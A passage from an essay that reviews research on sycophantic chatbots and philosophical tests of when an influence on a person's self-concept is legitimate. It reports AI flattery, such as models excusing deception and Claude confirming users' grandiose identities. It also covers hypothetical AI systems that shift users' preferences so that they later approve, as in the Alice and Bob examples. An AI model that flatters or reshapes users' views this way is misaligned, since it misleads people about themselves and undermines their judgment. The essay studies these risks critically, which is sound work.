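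These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and took no clear side on the rest. The forum's verdicts were majority votes, so some readers presumably sided with the writer.

A chatbot's endorsement can be hard to recognise. Stanford (2026) describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have misled their girlfriend by pretending to be unemployed for two years. A model responded that the user's actions were "unconventional" but seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

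Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments (they recorded their plans before collecting data) with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either took their side or criticised them.

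People who had received approval felt more in the right than those who had received criticism, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and about 1 point for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour, by 1 to 1.5 points for the imagined disputes and half a point for the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism.

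People trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its influence. Replies had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described a chatbot that simply agreed with them as "fair" or "honest". This supports Osler's worry that a chatbot's apparent neutrality makes people more willing to defer to it.

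Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so their experiments can't show how much of the difference came from each. They included no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in a separate study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more than the neutral group did, and they were no less able to take that person's perspective. This suggests that disapproval may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

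The experiment on real disputes also can't show that approval made people's judgments less accurate, because nobody had established who was in the wrong. For example, a woman who was right to refuse her brother a third loan should feel more confident after a good conversation about it. The imagined disputes at least had the forum's verdict for comparison.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, which had published the study. Meng accepts that sycophancy affected participants but questions the comparison with human advice. Meng points out that people flatter one another too, so highly rated comments from strangers may not represent the responses people get in real life (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that making chatbots less sycophantic might also make them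 seem less empathetic.

Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no one group of people is an ideal comparison for a chatbot, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral too. They don't know whether comparing chatbots with friends would produce a larger or smaller difference.

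Meng's objection weakens the claim that chatbots flatter people more than other people do, but it doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply. Maya's friends might take her side against the partner as readily as any chatbot. She would discount their support because they are her friends, but might not discount the chatbot's.

A person who feels in the right about one dispute is judging an action, not their own character. A man who concludes that he was right to shout at his brother may still think he has a bad temper. The experiments therefore show a change in how people judge their own conduct, which could affect their self-concept if it happened often enough.

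### Examples chosen to fit

A chatbot can also mislead people about themselves without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a case in which an AI system chooses examples that fit a user's guess, and the user treats them as a fair sample. Even a user who reasons perfectly from those examples will become more confident in the guess without getting closer to the truth.

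Suppose Maya thinks she is equally likely to be mainly a carer or an equal mixture of carer and fighter. If she is mainly a carer, 80% of the revealing episodes in her life show her caring for someone, compared with 50% if she is a mixture. She asks a chatbot that has access to their past conversations for examples of her being a carer, and it lists five. If it had picked five episodes at random and all of them showed her caring, she should be 91% sure that she is mainly a carer, because that result would be about ten times as likely if she were ((0.8 ÷ 0.5)⁵ ≈ 10.5). But the chatbot searched for caring episodes and would have found five in either case, so her confidence should stay at 50% even though every example is true.

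The paper tested the idea on people trying to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average over three rounds, although individuals varied a great deal. Random examples that fitted the true rule showed people numbers they hadn't expected. People's self-concept doesn't depend on a number puzzle, so the result applies to Maya only by analogy. She could protect herself by also asking the chatbot for examples of her fighting, and comparing how easily it finds each kind.

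### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing whether repeated validation gives people a more flattering self-concept. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

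Compared with the neutral group, people who used the agreeable chatbot did not reliably rate themselves higher relative to the average person. Judging by the published figures, any such effect was probably smaller than about a sixth of a standard deviation. They did rate themselves slightly higher relative to the particular people in their lives, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 12. They were also no less intellectually humble.

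This is mildly reassuring, but three weeks is a short time, and the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. Participants also kept seeing friends and family, who could correct a flattering self-image. A comparison with the average person would also miss many changes in self-concept. If Maya came to see herself as a carer instead of a fighter, she might still think herself just as good as before.

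The agreeable chatbot made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, with a rating of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, so they still had their main source of independent evidence about themselves. That could change over years of use, since friends take more effort and agree less often.

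### Trials of choices and moods

Most of the other trials measure what people do or how they feel after using a chatbot, and reveal little about their self-concepts. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether people follow a chatbot's personal advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 20-minute conversations, participants said they had followed advice about their health, careers and relationships. According to Anthropic, they were very likely to do so even when the stakes were high. The advice did not improve their well-being, according to the title of Luettgau and colleagues' 2025 paper. Some participants may have been planning to do what the chatbot advised anyway. And a person can follow advice to apply for a job without changing her mind about whether she would be good at it.

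Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran a trial of relationship advice. For five days, 992 people talked daily with a chatbot that either remembered earlier sessions, had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so answering the same questions every day could also have changed some ratings. In a pilot, the researchers saw the model intensify the emotions in a conversation, so they instructed it not to do this in the main trial. Ordinary chatbots may not have that instruction.

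The trial was mainly about closeness, reliance and what people disclose, so it can't show whether a chatbot that remembers Maya would have more influence on how she sees herself. It does suggest that people can come to feel close to a chatbot even if it doesn't remember them from one day to the next.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so longer use may not have caused these differences. Someone having a bad month might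 both withdraw from friends and turn to ChatGPT.

The differences between the assigned groups were small, and the researchers adjusted them for how long people talked. That adjustment makes the differences harder to interpret, because the type of chatbot also influenced how long people chose to talk. The four main measures were loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use. One of the personal topics was what people were most grateful for. Discussing this might well have affected how they saw themselves, but the four measures would not have detected that effect.

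Newer trials have also focused on loneliness. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may feel good and still leave people lonelier. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a two-week study of 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while talking to a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

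### Conversations that could go wrong

Sharma and colleagues studied how chatbots might affect people outside experiments by analysing 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rates of severe cases in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What could be distorted | What a severe case looks like | How common it was |
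|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. The risk was greatest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind.

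The rates mostly describe potential harm. A conversation could count as severe even if the user soon forgot about it. As in Anthropic's guidance study, Claude models did the rating. Sharma and colleagues compared these ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one step on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". That is reasonable agreement, but severe cases are so rare that even a tiny error rate matters. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,600 as severe for beliefs, half of its severe ratings for beliefs would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

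They also searched for signs that users had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their values. They found such signs for beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and for actions in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back to say so.

Some users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and then regretted it. The study's summaries, which paraphrase what users wrote, include "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users' self-concepts seem to have survived, since they could tell that the messages didn't sound like them. The regrets would not include a user who sent the same message and came to think of herself as someone who talks like that.

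Users seldom seem to object at the time. Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This suggests caution about training on such ratings, although people who click the buttons may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

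Many of the possible distortions of belief were about what someone else thought or felt, such as whether a former partner secretly loved the user, but the user's own identity and abilities were also a common subject. In the most extreme cases, users said that they were prophets, shamans or God, Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy", and the users built more elaborate identities on each reply. The Replika character in Jaswant Singh Chail's case similarly reassured him about being an assassin. As in his case, the conversations can't show whether these users would have held their beliefs without a chatbot.

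Value judgments are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, which they hold each person has to discover for themselves. They cite Carl Rogers, who believed everyone has a real self beneath a false front. Someone who thinks the self is made would describe the same conversations differently. For Korsgaard, Maya might have no settled view on whether caring matters more than winning until she commits herself to one. A chatbot that told her caring matters more could push her towards a commitment she hadn't thought through, but it couldn't distort a value she didn't yet have. And if Taylor is right that people work out their values in dialogue with others, a value Maya learns from someone else is no less her own.

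Suppose a mother asks Claude whether it was wrong to read her daughter's diary, and Claude says that it was. Sharma and colleagues' scheme counts even occasional requests for an opinion like this as a mild risk. But the mother might think about the answer, see why her daughter was so upset, and decide that privacy matters more to her than she had realised. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in their main sample, but they caution that this doesn't mean there were none. To identify one, a rater would need to know what the user valued before the conversation, and the user may have asked because she didn't know herself.

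## When is an influence on someone's self-concept legitimate?

The mother who asked Claude about the diary might come to think of herself as someone who respects other people's privacy. If she had no settled view of herself on this before, nobody can test the new one against her old values. Philosophers have proposed other tests. Some ask whether she approves of her new self-concept, or whether she would accept the way she formed it. Others ask whether the influence worked through her own judgment, or whether it left her able to trust herself and answer for what she believes. Most of these philosophers were writing about autonomy in general, so their tests need to be adapted somewhat for beliefs about oneself.

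### Approving of the result

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it, and another is glad of the craving. Frankfurt held that the glad addict has made the desire his own, whereas the reluctant one is at odds with his. Gerald Dworkin built a theory of autonomy on similar lines. If we apply their idea to self-concept, an influence is legitimate if the person would approve, on reflection, of the resulting view of herself. Philosophers call this approval reflective endorsement.

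Under the endorsement test, coming from somebody else doesn't count against a belief. A man may think of himself as someone who pays his debts because his grandmother told him so every Sunday. He didn't choose that influence, but if he has thought about the belief and stands by it, nobody is in a good position to tell him it isn't really his.

Frankfurt and Dworkin were discussing desires, though, and a self-concept consists of beliefs. People can approve of a belief because it seems true or because it is pleasant. If Maya learns that she talks over people, she may accept that it's true but hate it. A man whose chatbot calls him a gifted poet may love the idea and never show his poems to anyone. The test for traits and abilities should therefore be whether the person would still believe the description after looking at the evidence, while the test for values and roles can be whether she stands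 by them.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. This objection matters more when somebody else is involved, because a person who can change what Maya wants may also be able to change what she approves of wanting. Dworkin tried to exclude such cases by requiring "procedural independence", meaning that the approval itself must not come from hypnosis, manipulation or anything similar. But that requirement concerns how she came to approve, so it adds a condition beyond endorsement.

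### Accepting how it happened

John Christman's theory centres on a person's history. In 1991, he proposed asking whether she would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to that process at the time. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire, as if it were foreign to her, once she reflected on how she had acquired it. The change helps with cases like a man who became tough at a brutal boarding school. He would have resisted the school if he could, and he would never send his son there, but he values his toughness. His toughness fails the earlier test and passes the later one, which seems the better verdict.

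The choice blindness experiments show why an opinion's history matters. A participant who accepted a false answer about school funding as her own, and still held the new opinion a week later, might have approved of it if asked. But if the researchers then told her that the tablet had moved her mark, she might well feel that the opinion wasn't hers. In that case, her approval would have depended on not knowing where the opinion came from.

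Telling people about an influence doesn't always remove it, however. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to pick out real suicide notes from fakes, then gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were made up, students who had received high scores rated themselves better at the task than those with low ones. The effect largely disappeared only when the researchers also explained how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it. A person may therefore know the history of a belief about herself, feel no alienation from it, and still be under its influence.

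The main difficulty with Christman's test is that the person judging the history is a product of it. A woman from a devout family will reflect on her upbringing with the ideas it gave her, and so will a woman from an atheist one. Christman requires that nothing distort the reflection, and that the person would reach the same verdict in a range of circumstances. But then someone has to decide which influences distort reflection and which merely inform it, and the person's own verdict can't settle that.

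### Working through her own judgment

Another approach is to look at how the influence works. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion, by contrast, offers them reasons they can examine. Coercion takes options away from them, but usually openly.

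Their companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), cites reports that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". (Facebook denied offering such a tool.) Suppose a girl sees an advertisement for a skin cream at such a moment. It gives her no reason to think her skin is bad. It works because she is already inclined to believe the worst about herself and doesn't know that this is why she is seeing it. An observer who knew how the targeting worked could object without waiting to find out what she later thinks of herself. The objection would hold even if the cream were good for her skin.

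Some influences are legitimate, though, even if they don't work by argument. A teacher may treat a frightened pupil as capable until he becomes so, much as Maya's husband does with her patience in the Michelangelo example. Neither offers reasons, and the husband's method might stop working if he announced it. Susser and colleagues can reply that he isn't exploiting a weakness, but he is relying on her wish for his good opinion, as a flatterer does. Unlike the flatterer, he helps her towards an ideal she already has, and she would probably be touched if she found out. The reasons test doesn't capture these differences on its own, so it has to be combined with the other tests.

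Some manipulation is also open. A father who says "after all I've done for you" hides nothing, but he is using guilt to get around his son's judgment. Exploiting a weakness is normally deliberate, but with chatbots it may not be. Training on users' ratings might produce a chatbot that takes advantage of lonely people's wish for approval, even if nobody at the company planned it. It seems better to judge such cases by how the influence works than by what anyone intended, because otherwise a company could make its product acceptable by not finding out why people like it.

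### Still able to answer for herself

Theories of relational autonomy also consider how an influence affects the way a person regards herself and the way others regard her. Catriona Mackenzie, who wrote the reply to Strawson with Poltera, argued in 2014 that an autonomous person needs freedom, the skills to use it, and a view of herself as entitled to decide what matters in her life. That view takes self-trust and self-respect, which are hard to maintain if nobody treats her as having a say.

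Andrea Westlund adds that self-governing people are prepared to answer for their commitments when others question them. Her main example is a deeply deferential wife. If a friend asks why she always puts her husband's wishes first, she can only cite what he wants. She doesn't see why *she* should have to justify deferring to him. She may wholeheartedly approve of her life and have no complaint about how she came to live it. A nun who has vowed obedience, by contrast, may be able to tell her sceptical brother why she took the vow and what would make her reconsider it. Westlund would count the nun as autonomous, so she isn't condemning obedience or any other way of life in itself.

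On this approach, a legitimate influence leaves a person able to trust her own judgment and to answer for her view of herself. It also comes from someone she can challenge, because it is hard to practise answering for herself with someone who won't listen.

Critics worry that this test can add to the harm. Suppose a man has spent years convincing his wife that she can't manage money. She has little self-trust left and explains herself badly, but she knows that she wants to leave him. If her lack of self-trust means that she isn't autonomous, a doctor or a judge might feel entitled to discount what she wants. The test is safer for judging the husband than for judging her. He has wronged her by damaging her confidence, but that doesn't entitle anyone to overrule her.

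### When the influence produces the approval

An influence can change a person so that she approves of the change, and the person responsible can then cite her approval as a justification. This is a problem for all of these tests, but it is most serious for endorsement.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Eventually Alice eats badly, feels no guilt, and is truly satisfied with her assistant, though the Alice who made the original request would be horrified.

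In another example, an AI system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want to see them, but after becoming a conspiracy theorist he would want to see them all the time. Carroll and colleagues give the first exposure a value of −100 by Bob's original standards and each later one +100 by his new standards. If doing nothing scores zero, three exposures score as follows.

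| Whose standards count | Score for three exposures | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves him alone |

Judging by Bob's standards at the end amounts to the endorsement test, and it gives the system the strongest incentive to convert him. A single exposure would be enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on people's ratings is similar, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

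*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that gradually shifts its users' preferences towards its own ends and then appears to serve their wishes. Something similar can happen with a self-concept. A company that sells a companion chatbot might profit if its users think they are too sensitive for other people. If the chatbot keeps praising a man's sensitivity and criticizing his friends for lacking it, he may come to believe that only the chatbot understands him, and be grateful for it.

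Bob's initial standards are not necessarily the right ones. Carroll and colleagues show that a system that always uses a person's original standards can trap him. If Bob first uses it after his conversion, it will keep him a conspiracy theorist, and pull him back if he ever loses interest. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a user's initial preferences might likewise encourage the unhealthy ways of thinking that brought him to therapy. Original standards can also lead a person into a life he will hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that always served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

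The numbers also don't show whether a change is good or bad. Suppose an AI system nags Bob, a lonely man who dreads company, into joining a choir. He hates the idea beforehand but loves the choir once he belongs. The scores could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, but most people would be glad that the system had nagged him. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can reverse people's intuitions. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know something besides who approves and when.

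### What history adds

The history test supplies some of what is missing. If Bob's system chose the conspiracy theories because people who believe them spend longer online, he might resent finding that out. The singer would be less likely to resent learning that someone wanted him to have friends. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which discusses AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, similarly concludes that developers need to understand why a person's judgments changed before deciding which judgments to follow.

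But Bob the conspiracy theorist might accept the history too. He might say that the system had to show him the theories against his will because nobody wants to wake up. If a process shapes how someone judges processes, asking them afterwards whether they accept it has the same weakness as asking whether they accept the result.

One remedy is to ask people beforehand. If Bob had said last year, "Please challenge my political views, even if I complain", he would at least have agreed to risk changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent what people want to happen to their own preferences. They suggest that letting people evaluate the move from one set of preferences to another might capture legitimacy and autonomy better. Bob could then approve of being persuaded by good evidence and disapprove of being worn down by a system, even if he ended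 up with the same opinion either way. But he couldn't foresee every influence, and sometimes a person only learns to value a kind of change by going through it.

### Trying to become someone

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to acquire a value they don't yet have. A student takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, which so far mostly bores her. She can't fully explain why it is worth loving, because she would need to love it already to see why. She may need a cruder motive, such as a good grade or a bar of chocolate, to get through a symphony, but she knows these aren't the real point. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they stand in for better reasons she hopes to have later.

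Callard's account gives later approval a respectable role. Suppose Maya volunteers on the ward because she wants to become someone who finds that work worthwhile, though she admits she doesn't yet fully see its worth. The nurses teach her to notice when a patient is frightened. If she later thinks of herself as a carer and is glad, her approval completes something she was trying to do. Bob had no such aim, because he never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist. Callard's account also allows a great deal of outside influence, because aspirants depend on teachers.

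But a recruit to a cult may also be an aspirant. He senses that he doesn't yet understand the teachings, works hard, leans on those who seem further along, and is glad afterwards. Callard can reply that the music student is learning to appreciate something of real value and the recruit isn't. That is probably right, but neither the student nor the recruit can establish it from their own experience alone. Her account distinguishes people who change themselves from people whom others change, but it can't show on its own whether the change was for the better.

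### Giving weight to earlier and later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person whose values change rather like a group whose members disagree. He argues that she should judge each possible future by averaging how her past, present and future selves would rate it, with some selves perhaps counting more than others.

Suppose Maya now rates a life in law at 60 out of 100 and a life in nursing at 40. After some years, she would rate whichever life she had chosen at 70. If her later rating gets 60% of the weight, law scores 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66 and nursing scores 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 58, so she should stay in law.

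Suppose an adviser could influence Maya until she rated her life as a nurse at 90, with nothing else about that life any better. Nursing would then score 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70, and she should retrain. The adviser would have made his recommendation correct by producing a self who agrees with it. Pettigrew's approach can avoid this result by giving little weight to a self that somebody manufactured, but someone has to decide which selves those are, because averaging can't identify them.

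It does keep a person from listening only to her present self, which would never give her a good reason to grow, or only to her later self, which would leave her at the mercy of whoever shaped that self. It also reminds an adviser that the Maya who objects today is one of the people he owes something to.

Carroll and colleagues find a flaw in each of eight ways of choosing whose preferences an AI system should serve. The most cautious rule allows a system to act only if every version of the person who might result would be at least as happy with the outcome as if the system had done nothing. Under that rule, the system in Bob's case could only do nothing. The rule would also silence most good advisers. If Maya's sister could speak only when every possible Maya would be glad of it, including the one who never forgives criticism, she would hardly ever say anything useful.

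Carroll and colleagues remain fairly optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should count. That is true, but friends usually know things that Carroll and colleagues' models leave out, such as that the man in the choir used to sing and stopped after his divorce.

### Checks that don't depend on approval

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and try to limit how the systems do so. They keep an endorsement requirement, under which a person looking back at the end should not much prefer a readily available alternative to what actually happened. Bob the conspiracy theorist would easily meet this requirement, so Kanwal and Tran's other constraints have to rule out cases like his.

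One of these would limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Depending on the setting, that might mean leaving the person alone or giving them a human tutor. The limit makes a sudden conversion harder, but it restricts good and bad changes equally, so it would slow the lonely man's liking for the choir as much as Bob's liking for conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a comparison with doing nothing works badly for people who are already heading toward harm, such as addiction.

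Another constraint is that a system must not, on average, make someone's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs influence what they want. This rules out converting Bob with false stories, even if he is pleased afterwards. Applied to self-concepts, it would also forbid telling a man who writes dull poems that he is a gifted poet. But the constraint is harder to apply to self-fulfilling descriptions. If a coach tells a nervous runner with an even chance of finishing a marathon that she can finish, the coach makes her belief less accurate that day, but she may finish partly because she believed it. A good coach can usually avoid the problem by saying, "You can do this if you keep to the plan."

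Kanwal and Tran make clear that the constraint doesn't cover disagreements about values, such as whether caring matters more than winning. They also don't say how much change is too much, which a developer would have to decide.

According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), the person being influenced should still have real options, understand their consequences, and be able to refuse, leave or revise her aims. Her approval means more if she could still change her mind than if she couldn't. Other people can also observe this, for example by seeing whether a wife still has her own friends and bank account, and whether she ever disagrees with her husband in front of him.

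Time away from the source of an influence is also a useful check. A wife whose husband has led her to believe that her memory is hopeless might stay with her brother for two weeks and find that she knows where she put everything. She would then have evidence about her memory that her husband had no chance to influence. The check can mislead, though, because distance weakens good influences too. A man who thinks of himself as someone who doesn't drink may be less sure of it after two weeks away from the friends who help him stay sober. The check works best for beliefs about traits and abilities, which the person can test. For values, it shows only whether the person holds them without support, and many good values need support.

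### Four influences compared

The tests are easier to compare on the same cases. Suppose Maya's sister tells her, "You talk over people. You did it to Priya twice on Sunday." Maya is hurt, thinks about it, and decides it's true. Suppose her watch also leads her to think she is lazy, as described earlier, and a chatbot praises whatever she writes, which convinces her that she is exceptionally perceptive. Suppose, too, that she had a partner who kept telling her she had misremembered things, until she stopped trusting her memory.

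| | Would she approve of the result? | Would she accept the history? | Does it work through her judgment? | Can she answer for herself, and answer back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's frank remark | She thinks it true but dislikes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fitness score | No, once she remembers that she bought the watch for her back | Partly, since she chose the watch but not the new standard | Partly, since the count is correct but "lazy" doesn't follow | She can't argue with it, but she can take it off |
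| Flattering chatbot | Yes, until she checks | Probably not, if she learns that it praises nearly everyone | No | Unclear |
| Undermining partner | Possibly, after some years | No, but she may not trust her memory of it | No | No |

If approving of a self-concept only means being happy with it, the endorsement test gets the human cases backwards. The sister's influence fails, while the partner's may pass, because Maya could come to feel grateful to him for remembering things for her. If the test instead asks whether Maya would still believe the description after looking at the evidence, the sister's influence correctly passes. This version works less well for the partner, because Maya has to rely on her memory to weigh the evidence about her memory.

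The partner's influence fails the history test, but Maya may be unable to apply that test. She would have to remember who said what, and he has taught her that she can't. The reasons and relationship tests don't have this problem because an outsider can apply them. A friend who watches him correct Maya all evening about things the friend also remembers can see what he is doing, even if Maya defends him.

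The tests conflict most in the case of the chatbot. Maya approves of what it says about her, and it has made her more confident, which seems good for her self-trust. She can also disagree with it whenever she likes, but that freedom is worth little because the chatbot gives in so easily that she never has to defend her view.

The watch does moderately badly on most tests, yet few people would call its influence a serious wrong. Nobody is trying to make Maya think she is lazy. She can also correct the mistake by asking again about her back, whereas her partner has damaged the memory she would need to correct him. The seriousness of an illegitimate influence seems to depend largely on whether the person can still undo it. This supports the relationship test, even though Maya can't argue with the watch, so it technically fails part of the test.

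### Must the adviser be answerable too?

Some philosophers think a chatbot is the wrong kind of thing to advise people about themselves, however good its advice. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, starts from Jürgen Habermas's account of conversation, in which a person who says something seriously claims that it is true, that it is appropriate to say, and that she means it. Others can challenge each claim. Maya could ask whether she really did interrupt Priya twice, what business it is of her sister's, and whether her sister means it or is just annoyed about something else.

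Monti argues that a chatbot can't vouch for such claims because it has no experience of the world, no shared life with its user and no feelings to be sincere about. It may change its answer when a user objects, but it can't question the rules its developers gave it. Monti calls it a "linguistic machine", which performs like a speaker without being one. If a chatbot helps Maya reinterpret what she wants, she does all the rethinking herself, though it feels like a conversation.

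Monti also worries about society as a whole. People judge their own desires with words like "noble" and "petty", which they learn from one another and can dispute. A company or government whose chatbot talks to millions could change that vocabulary without having to justify itself to anyone. Monti describes this as a linguistic form of value capture and, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, as domination, meaning a power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices. Monti identifies this risk but doesn't measure it, and also cites research suggesting that the values models express shift erratically with context and language, which would make it harder to push everyone in one direction.

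Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that the user also wrongs herself. When people respect each other, each recognises the other's authority to make moral demands and expects the same recognition in return. A chatbot can't return that recognition, so in their view a user who treats one as if it could fails to respect her own dignity. The 2026 journal version applies this argument to customer service and looking up information as well as to advice and companionship.

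That seems too broad. Someone who types "please" to a customer service chatbot is probably just being polite out of habit. The argument is more convincing about a man who has hurt his brother, asks a chatbot whether he is forgiven, and feels relieved when it says yes. He has treated the chatbot as if it had the standing to forgive him, and has let it settle whether he is still a good brother, when only his brother could do either.

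A more general reply is that people have always learned about themselves from sources that can't be held accountable. A woman may recognise her own jealousy in a novel by an author who died a century ago. A man may see from his diary that he has made the same resolution every January since 2015. Neither of them can get an answer to an objection. Requiring every source to be accountable would rule out some of the best help people have in understanding themselves.

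But a chatbot differs from a novel or a diary in important ways. A novelist writes the same words for every reader, so the woman can compare her reaction with her friends' and read critics who disagree with the book. The novel also wasn't written about her, so she has to decide for herself whether it applies. A diary contains only what its owner put there, and he usually knows that. A chatbot writes about one particular person, in private, and adjusts to what that person has just said. It can seem like a conversation partner, but it can't take responsibility any more than a book can. Books and diaries therefore show that an adviser needn't always be answerable, but not that a chatbot is as harmless as they are.

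Part of the answer may be to separate two things people expect of someone who answers for what they say. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf distinguishes a subjective side of answerability, which concerns the actor's own reasons, from an objective side, which includes whether others can understand what the actor did. A chatbot might manage some of the objective side by, for instance, showing Maya which of her messages led it to call her a carer. She could then check whether it had overlooked her other messages, though the chatbot still couldn't be ashamed of having been careless with her.

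People can take on the responsibility that a chatbot can't. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes a responsibility gap as a case where no human controlled an event or could have predicted it. A new law can fill such a gap by making someone accountable. With flattery, the gap may be small to begin with. Developers can't foresee every sentence a chatbot will produce, but they can test how often it flatters people and change it after release. A company that knows its chatbot tells nearly everyone they are exceptionally perceptive could have predicted what the chatbot told Maya.

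Holding the company responsible wouldn't give Maya anyone to argue with on the evening she is deciding what to believe about herself. She could show the conversation to her sister, who would probably have her own opinion on whether Maya is "exceptionally perceptive", and who would have to face Maya the next day if that opinion was wrong.

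## How should an AI system answer a question about who someone is?

The conversation Maya shows her sister will depend largely on how developers trained the chatbot to respond. Suppose she has told it that she spent twelve Saturdays on a hospital ward, that her hands shook when a client collapsed in her office, and that her savings would last a year. Then she types, "Am I someone who could do this?"

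She is asking partly whether she would cope with night shifts and anatomy exams, and partly whether she wants this enough. She may also want to hear that the idea isn't ridiculous. A developer could train the chatbot to decline to say what kind of person she is, to ask questions that help her think, to give a candid view and explain its basis and limits, or to play whatever role she chooses.

### Declining to characterise her

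A chatbot that declines to answer might reply: "I can't tell that from a conversation. The college can tell you what the course demands, and the nurses you help on Saturdays have seen you at work."

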